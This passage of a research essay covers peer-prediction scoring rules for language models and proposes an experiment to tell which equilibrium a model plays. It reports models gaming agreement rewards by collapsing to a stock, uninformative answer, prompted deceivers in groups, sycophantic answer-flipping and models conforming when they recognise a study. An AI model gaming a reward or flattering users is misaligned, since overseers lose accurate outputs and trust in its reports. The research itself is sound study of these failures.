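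The researchers also tested groups with several deceivers, using four copies of Llama-3.1-8B that differed only in whether the prompt told them to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when at least two were. With a much smaller expert of 360 million parameters, whatever the mix, a copy generally scored higher by being honest than it would have if it alone had switched to deception. The researchers suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the source because it cannot work out the answer itself, so a misleading source harms the prediction more and lowers its own score more. The deceivers were following instructions and had not settled on one uninformative answer, so the tests do not show how well the score would work against herding.

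The training experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy.
2. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them under instructions to deceive, answered questions, and an expert with only 135 million parameters supplied the scores.
3. The researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

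Training on peer scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly, which is striking for such a small expert. But three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest, and neither the peers nor the scores changed as the model learned, so the model and its peers could not drift together towards a constant answer. Here too, no model read the payment rule or chose between equilibria.

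### Bayesian Truth Serum as a vote and as a reward

The Bayesian Truth Serum gives higher scores to answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. It uses the respondents' own predictions instead of a separate expert's, and these predictions were the weak point in the code review test.

Suppose three of four models call a piece of code faulty and one calls it sound. If the models predicted on average that 85% would say "faulty", then "sound" wins because it is surprisingly common, at 25% against a predicted 15%. This is useful when the lone dissenter knows something the others have missed and their predictions reflect it. Liu argues that the models' stated confidences are samples of text, not coherent beliefs. If so, overruling the majority based on such numbers will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Errors the models share because of their training data make this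 problem worse.

Both explanations fit the loss of about one percentage point relative to a majority vote, though Liu did not separate their effects. A smaller check on 150 general questions showed the same pattern. The method did make the system's confidence more accurate, reducing one standard measure of miscalibration by 21% to 32%. The four models received no rewards, so they had no equilibrium to choose.

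*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the score as a training reward to stop a model from changing its answer to please the user. The model reads a true-or-false question together with the user's opinion and produces a group of responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how the group will answer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. If 60% of the responses say "true" when the group predicted 50%, "true" earns log(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.18 and "false" earns log(0.4 / 0.5) = −0.22. Each response also gets a separate score for its prediction.

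The share of answers that flipped under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the predictions seems to have been essential, because the improvement disappeared when the researchers dropped the prediction score. That may help explain why an untrained panel did worse with the same rule.

The scores in a group add up to zero whatever the responses are, so the group can't raise its total score by agreeing on a constant answer. Players likewise can't raise their total payment this way when the designer balances the budget. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried three other peer scores, and theirs is one of the few studies to compare several in training.

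| Payment rule | Does it make truth a best-paid equilibrium? | Does it pay more for rarer answers? | Did it reduce flipping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | No | No | No |
| The same, with randomisation | Yes | No | No |
| Peer Truth Serum | No | Yes | Yes |

They conjecture that the extra score for rare answers produced the improvement, and that it made no difference whether the truthful equilibrium scored highest. Four rules and one dataset are too few to settle this, but the conjecture fits how training works. Training changes a model in small steps towards whichever of its current responses score better, so a distant equilibrium with higher scores has no influence unless a series of small improvements leads to it. The researchers' theory assumes that the responses are strategic agents, but the experiment does not show a model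 weighing one equilibrium against another.

### When agreement itself is the reward

Many developers now use a simpler reward that resembles output agreement. The model answers the same question many times, and each response earns 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The method requires no answer key, so it can run on any set of questions.

On a single question, the most common answer earns the reward, so training makes it more common, and it then earns the reward more reliably. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the model's initially most likely answer rises to 1 under such a reward, whether or not that answer is right. This helps if the model is usually right. A model that gives the right answer 60% of the time would learn to give it every time.

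In the two-signal game, honest players hold different signals and miss some of the reward, so a constant answer earns more than honesty. Here, all the responses come from the same prompt, so a model earns the full reward either by always giving its own best answer to each question or by answering 0 to every question. Because the two strategies earn the same reward, the outcome depends on which is easier to learn.

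In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, sampling 32 responses to each, and saw its answers go from informative to uninformative. At first, accuracy on new problems rose about as fast as it did under training with the correct answers, and it peaked at roughly double the starting level. On a hard set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the rate of agreement among responses jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the problem. On an easier set, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes through the data.

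This is a constant-report strategy, and the model reached it from prompts that contained only mathematics problems, with no payment table, example or reason to think about peers. The model did not choose an equilibrium as a player reading the rules might, but the buyer of the answers would be no better off than if it had.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

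- **Stopping early.** Correct answers to 1% of the problems were enough to show when accuracy had peaked.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took the majority answers from the original model once and trained on those, instead of recomputing them as the model changed. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy.
- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of the problems on which the original model agreed with itself most. Training on these remained stable for three passes through the data.

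Fixed labels work because the model's peers no longer change with it, as in the training experiment of Qiu and colleagues. If the model starts answering 0 to everything, it stops matching the old labels and loses the reward. On easier problems, the model gains less from a stock answer because it already agrees with itself. The model also avoided the stock answer when it trained on only 30 competition problems. It came to repeat the same answer each time it saw a given problem, for nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high, which suggests that the answers still depended on the problem.

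Later work suggests that success also depends on what the model already knows. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics and science, learned useful skills in those subjects from rewards based on their own answers. A small Llama model did so only after the researchers fine-tuned it on worked-out reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes two newer safeguards. Co-Rewarding requires agreement across differently worded versions of related questions and takes labels from a copy of the model that changes slowly. TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. The survey notes that the reward still comes from the model's own answers, so it can't guarantee that they are correct. According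 to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), other studies have also reported collapses, and it is still unclear when training without labels works.

Subtracting the agreement between answers to different questions, as the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule does, would remove the reward for answering 0 to everything. It would still reward a model for giving the same wrong answer every time it is asked a particular question, provided that its answers varied from question to question.

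An algorithm that searches for labels can also arrive at uninformative answers, even when no reward is involved. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for labeling thousands of claims as true or false without human help. It looks for a set of labels in which a language model can predict each label from all the others. Marking every claim "true" satisfies this almost perfectly, so the algorithm also uses a simple consistency check: two different answers to one question can't both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A.

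The check mattered more for some tasks than for others. Without it, the search rarely settled on a single label for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but almost always did when the task was to say which of two chatbot responses was better. With the check, a model trained on the labels reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, close to the 92.0% from training on correct labels. On the chatbot comparisons, the model reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% from training on human labels.

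The check alone would not prevent inversion in these comparisons, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves every such pair consistent. The meaning of the words makes inversion less likely, since the language model is more likely to call a true claim "true" than "false". This doesn't help when the intended labels follow a rule the model could not infer. In one test, where the preferred poems were those that mentioned the sun, the labels were no better than chance.

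A consistency check can only detect claims that cannot all be true. In the binary peer prediction game, every combination of signals can occur, so a player who reports x on every task never contradicts itself.

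## How to tell which equilibrium a model is playing

A direct experiment could answer many of the questions that evidence from other games leaves open. The design proposed below, which nobody appears to have run, uses the probabilities from the numerical example and states each player's signal in the prompt, so the experimenter always knows what a player saw.

### Measuring the strategy

We can't identify two players' strategies from how often they agree. Two honest players agree 63% of the time, and so do two who both invert their signals and two who ignore their signals and each say x about 76% of the time.

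An experimenter can identify a model's strategy by estimating *p*, the probability that it reports x after seeing x, and *q*, the probability that it reports x after seeing y. The difference *p* − *q* measures how much the report depends on the signal. It is 1 if the model always reports the signal it saw, −1 if it always reports the opposite, and 0 if its reports don't depend on the signal, as with constant answers or coin tosses.

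If *n* independent reports follow a given signal, the standard error of the estimated chance is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of *p* is largest when *p* is 0.5. With 200 reports per signal, it is at most √(0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.035, and the standard error of *p* − *q* is at most 0.05. These errors are small enough to distinguish truthful reporting from a constant answer, and even from the equilibrium in which players report x after seeing x only 85% of the time.

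The calculation assumes independent replies, which repeated calls to one model may not provide. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wants to match the other and the other wants to differ. Each decision came in 12 versions that varied the letters naming the options and the order of the options. When the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either option, Gemma 4 chose the first one listed in all 1,440 replies. Because the order varied, its pooled choices split evenly between the two actions even though it had not randomised.

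A model with the same habit in the peer prediction game would appear to be at (0.5, 0.5). The experimenter should therefore estimate *p* and *q* separately for each version of the prompt, and calculate the standard error from how much these estimates vary between versions. If the model always gives the same reply to a given version, 200 replies spread over 12 versions contain no more information than 12 replies, one per version, and the standard error can reach 0.14.

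Averages can also hide a mixture of strategies. If half of the conversations are honest and half are inverted, the average is again (0.5, 0.5). Asking for reports on two tasks in each conversation helps, because a player who sees x on one task and y on the other reveals its whole strategy by showing what it reports for each signal. In repeated play, the hidden Markov method that Gao and colleagues used can separate strategies that change over time.

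### Checking for an equilibrium

An honest model is not necessarily playing the truthful equilibrium, since that also depends on its peers. Suppose copies of a model play output agreement, and their strategy is (0.95, 0.40). Most of their reports are honest after either signal. But a copy that sees y faces a peer who says x with probability

0.336 × 0.95 + 0.664 × 0.40 = 0.585

The copy would do better to say x, so these mostly honest players are not in equilibrium.

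This check uses only the players' actual strategies. To test whether a model is responding to what it expects, the experimenter can ask it for the probability that the peer will report x, then compare the model's report with the best reply to that forecast. The table gives the correct forecast for each strategy the peer might use.

| Peer's strategy | Forecast after seeing x | Forecast after seeing y | Best reply under output agreement | Best reply under Dasgupta–Ghosh |
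|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.589 | 0.336 | Truth | Truth |
| Inverted | 0.411 | 0.664 | Inversion | Inversion |
| Always x | 1 | 1 | Always x | Any |
| Always y | 0 | 0 | Always y | Any |
| Fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | Any | Any |

Under output agreement, x is the best report whenever the model forecasts a probability above one half that its peer will report x. A model that sees y, forecasts 0.9 and still reports y is not giving a best reply, so its honesty is more likely to come from habit than from strategy. A model that forecasts 1 after x and 0 after y has probably assumed that its peer saw the same signal. That forecast is wrong, although honesty is the best reply to it.

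Under Dasgupta–Ghosh, the model must forecast its peer's report on two tasks, the shared task and one the model did not see. Reporting x is best if the model gives x a higher probability on the shared task than on the other. The forecasts must be probabilities, because a simple guess at each report can hide this difference. For example, a player that sees y and has an honest peer should guess y for both tasks, which would suggest that it is indifferent between reports. Its probabilities of y, 0.664 for the shared task and 0.55 for the other, show that it should report y. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses a suitable test, which counts an action as consistent if no other action has a higher expected payoff under the probabilities the model stated.

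A model can also pass by luck. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) recommends publishing the pass rate for random choices alongside the model's own. Under output agreement, random reports pass half the time unless the forecast is exactly 0.5. Under Dasgupta–Ghosh, every report passes if the model expects a constant answer from its peer, so the test provides no information in that case.

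### When to ask for the forecast

Asking for the forecast first may change the report, because a model that would have repeated its signal by default now has to consider its peer. If the forecast comes second, the model may choose a number that justifies the report it has already given.

In human experiments, asking people about their beliefs can affect how they then play. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, therefore asked models for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations. Kingston and colleagues did the same, but their two prompts described the opponent differently, which may explain some of the mismatches they found. The two prompts should therefore be identical apart from the final question. Even then, a model that answers partly at random can state a belief in one conversation that doesn't match its decision in the other.

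The best design has four groups: report only, report then forecast, forecast then report, and report and forecast in separate conversations. Comparing reports from the first and third groups shows whether asking for a forecast first changes what the model reports.

If the prompt also offers a reward for the forecast, a cautious player could hedge by reporting x while forecasting that the peer will say y. Rewarding only one of the two answers, chosen at random, prevents this hedging, as *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) notes.

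A model may not base its choice on its forecast, even when the forecast is carefully elicited. In situations where the models' moves responded to the information shown to them, Kingston and colleagues found that two small models chose a best reply to their stated belief 17 to 19 percentage points more often than chance, while a third did no better than chance. Yamin and colleagues found only small discrepancies for the strongest models in medical diagnosis tasks. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) is also fairly encouraging, because accurate beliefs about the opponent were associated with better moves in most of the repeated games it covers.

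In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical models to read beliefs from language models' internal activity. In four of five tests, these internal beliefs were more accurate than the beliefs the language models stated. The language models also often failed to choose the best reply to their internal beliefs, especially when that reply came second in the list of options. A mismatch between a model's forecast and its report could therefore mean that the model didn't give a best reply, or that it didn't state the belief it was using.

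A more direct test is to tell the model how its peer plays. The peer can be a program that follows one of the strategies in the table, and the prompt can describe that program accurately. Under output agreement, this would distinguish a model that chooses best replies from one that is honest out of habit, because only the first would change its reports to suit the program.

### The conditions to compare

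The main experiment tests three payment rules (flat pay, output agreement and Dasgupta–Ghosh) at each of the five levels of explicitness described earlier, so that a difference between rules can't come from a difference in how fully the prompts explained them. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study of culture that lacked this kind of control. The study used Chinese prompts for simulated Chinese subjects and English prompts for simulated Americans, so nobody could tell the effect of culture from that of language.

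Two levels have the same wording under every rule: the prompt that doesn't mention payment and the one that only says honesty pays. There are therefore 11 different prompts instead of 15. The claim that honesty pays would be false under flat pay, so the experimenter should use it only with a rule that rewards honesty. With 200 conversations per prompt for each of the two signals, a one-shot experiment takes 4,400 conversations per model, before any controls.

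Every player should report on two tasks, even under flat pay and output agreement, because Dasgupta–Ghosh requires two and the number of tasks should not vary with the payment rule. The stakes also differ between rules. Under output agreement, players who all give a constant answer earn 0.37 more than honest players, while under Dasgupta–Ghosh honest players earn only 0.125 more than players who give a constant answer. Tripling the Dasgupta–Ghosh payments makes the two gaps almost equal in size. The original payments are worth testing too, since Han and colleagues found that rescaling alone can change models' choices.

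Repeated play is another factor, so each model would play perhaps 20 rounds in one continuing conversation and see its peers' earlier reports. Wang and colleagues recommend using a single conversation for tasks with several decisions. The flat-pay players also need partners and the same kind of history, both of which they lacked in the candy game.

A history of past rounds can create patterns in a model's reports that are unrelated to payment. Foster asked models to choose each of two options with probability one half and showed them their own earlier choices. Five of the six models switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. A model in a peer prediction game might likewise try to keep its reports at 45% x, so some groups should see only their peers' past reports to avoid this. Models may also track their peers less well in later rounds. Sobotka and colleagues found that by round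 10 the match between models' internal belief updates and correct ones had fallen below half its initial level.

### A case where honesty can lose money

An experiment can distinguish correlated agreement from Dasgupta–Ghosh in a binary game only if the signals are negatively correlated, as in the earlier example of two players drawing balls from one bag without replacement.

If both players use one strategy on all their tasks, the expected payment under Dasgupta–Ghosh is

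−(1/6) × (*p* − *q*) × (*p′* − *q′*)

Under correlated agreement, the minus sign disappears, so two honest players gain 1/6 each instead of losing it.

Under Dasgupta–Ghosh, a player does best by inverting if its peer is honest and being honest if its peer inverts. One honest player and one inverter therefore form an equilibrium, in which each earns 1/6. But copies with identical prompts have no way to decide which of them should invert, and if both do, each loses 1/6. The only equilibria in which both players use the same strategy are uninformative.

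The bag separates two kinds of reasoning that both lead to honesty in the ordinary Dasgupta–Ghosh game. A model that chooses the strategy that scores best when everyone uses it should switch from honesty to a constant answer, or any other uninformative strategy, and score 0. A model that chooses the best reply on the assumption that its peer is honest should invert its answers.

### What each hypothesis predicts

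The table shows the predictions when the prompt explains the payment rule and the player understands it, except where a row says otherwise.

| How the model chooses | No payment mentioned, or flat pay | Output agreement | Dasgupta–Ghosh | Bag, Dasgupta–Ghosh | Bag, correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest out of habit | Truth | Truth | Truth | Truth | Truth |
| Picks what pays best if everybody does the same | No preference | Constant | Truth | Constant or random | Truth |
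| Gives the best reply to a peer it expects to be honest | No preference | Truth | Truth | Inversion | Truth |
| Looks for an obvious answer to match on and overlooks the penalty | No preference | Constant | Constant | Constant | Unclear |
| Recalls that peer prediction rewards honesty | No preference | Truth | Truth | Truth | Truth |
| Chooses the first option | First option | First option | First option | First option | First option |

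"No preference" means that the payments don't favor either report, so another habit, possibly honesty, will determine what the model reports. Flat pay alone therefore can't show what a model would do for a reward. A model that looks for an obvious answer has no clear choice in the last column because that rule rewards the two players for giving different reports.

The assurance is the least informative level, because every kind of model in the table except the last might report truthfully when assured that honesty will be rewarded.

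More detailed instructions should not change the answers of a model that is honest out of habit, but they should move a model that compares what everybody would earn towards the answers in its row of the table. If a model chooses best replies, a list of the equilibrium payoffs could make it less confident that its peer will be honest, and so lead it to give a constant answer under output agreement.

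In repeated play, the habitually honest model should again stay honest. Under output agreement, a model that chooses best replies should switch to a constant answer once enough of its peers give that answer. Under Dasgupta–Ghosh, it should stay honest as long as its peers' reports are positively correlated with the truth, and have no preference between answers if those reports become constant.

### Labels, frequencies and partners

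Foster's 12 versions are a suitable control for labels and order. They use three pairs of letters, assign each pair to the two actions both ways round, and list the options in both orders. Labels can have a large effect. When Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered without reasoning first, it chose an option 48 percentage points more often when the label was Z than when it was W. Both players need the same letters, or a rule about matching would make no sense, but the order of the options should be shuffled separately for each player. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes a similar scheme for repeated games, with a random pair of letters in each trial and a new order in each round.

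A model might also always answer y because it is the more common signal. Swapping the probabilities of x and y in half of the prompts shows whether the model follows the more common signal or prefers a label. Alternatively, giving x a probability of 0.25 in state A and 0.75 in state B makes both signals equally common. Honest players then match 62.5% of the time and still earn 0.125 under Dasgupta–Ghosh.

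What a model knows about its peer may also matter. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game where each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. For 21 of them, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0, the equilibrium, against other AI models. Kim interprets this change as self-awareness, but it more directly shows that the models expected AI opponents to reason further than humans. In peer prediction, a model told that its peer is a copy of itself might be more confident that both will give the same constant answer, or more confident that the copy will be honest.

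In a one-shot game, only the description of the partner can affect the report, because the model receives no other information about its partner. The experimenter can therefore collect reports under several descriptions ("a copy of you", "another AI model", "a person") and then pair them so that each description is true. In repeated play, the actual partner matters too. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, but every pairing with a certain smaller model ended in mutual betrayal. Experiments with repeated play should therefore pair each model with other models as well as with copies of itself.

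### Permission, recognition and arithmetic

The candy game's instructions made clear that a player could claim either sweet. A language model may need similar permission before it will misreport, but it could also take that permission as a hint to misreport. The experiment should compare a neutral request for a report, a statement that either report is allowed, and an instruction to report the signal received. For each wording, the effect of output agreement is the difference between the model's reports under output agreement and its reports under flat pay.

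*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) shows how much a short instruction can affect a model's play. Models chose how many of ten points to contribute to a common pool. When both players were told to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less if it believed it was playing against itself. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were told to maximise their own payoff, the same belief tended to make them contribute more. In a second study with reworded prompts and no request for reasoning, the drop for GPT-4o shrank to 0.5 points, so testing one wording is not enough to establish an effect.

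A model may also recognise the experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated a famous study of conformity in which actors all give the same wrong answer to an easy question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed the actors 83% of the time when the prompt named the study, and never when it didn't. When Bose replaced the lines used in the original study with invented material, the model still conformed 39% of the time if the prompt named the study. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named it.

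An experimenter can adapt this design by naming peer prediction in half of the prompts, avoiding technical terms in the other half, and using both the candy story and an unfamiliar one. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, found that words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" led models to repeat familiar scenarios instead of working through the payoffs. The bag also helps, because a model with a memorised preference for honesty loses money there under Dasgupta–Ghosh.

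Finally, a model may misunderstand the payments or get the probabilities wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend comprehension questions for complex tasks. These could ask for the payment in a few examples and for the chance that the peer saw the same signal. It is better to ask them in a separate conversation so that they don't influence the report. Some prompts should also state the probabilities, 0.589 and 0.664. If that changes the reports, the model's arithmetic was part of the problem.

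Removing faulty replies is riskier. Cera Palatsi and colleagues used a second model to discard answers with mathematical or logical errors, after which the remaining choices of a small Llama model closely resembled human choices. In peer prediction, a filter might remove more replies from models that report honestly without calculating than from those that reason their way to a constant answer. Researchers should report results with and without the filter, along with the share of invalid answers.

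A model can also calculate an equilibrium correctly and then not play it. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read from his game, the model worked out the right probabilities for randomising and then argued for a single action. Models came much closer to prescribed probabilities when they could use a random-number tool. Without one, they are unlikely to play the partly random equilibria of output agreement, even if they can calculate them.

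The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, also needs checking. Wang and colleagues suggest using the default, and found that changing the temperature didn't affect how rationally four models made budget decisions. But when Kingston and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.2, the number of cases in which a model's move never varied with the situation fell from 16 to 5 out of 46. So a model that gives a constant report at temperature 0 might not do so at a slightly higher temperature.

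Kingston and colleagues also warn that a longer prompt might by itself stop a model from giving the same response every time. Detailed payment rules make prompts longer, so some of the short prompts should include irrelevant text of the same length as the rules. If that text changes the reports as much as the rules do, the change can't be attributed to the payments.
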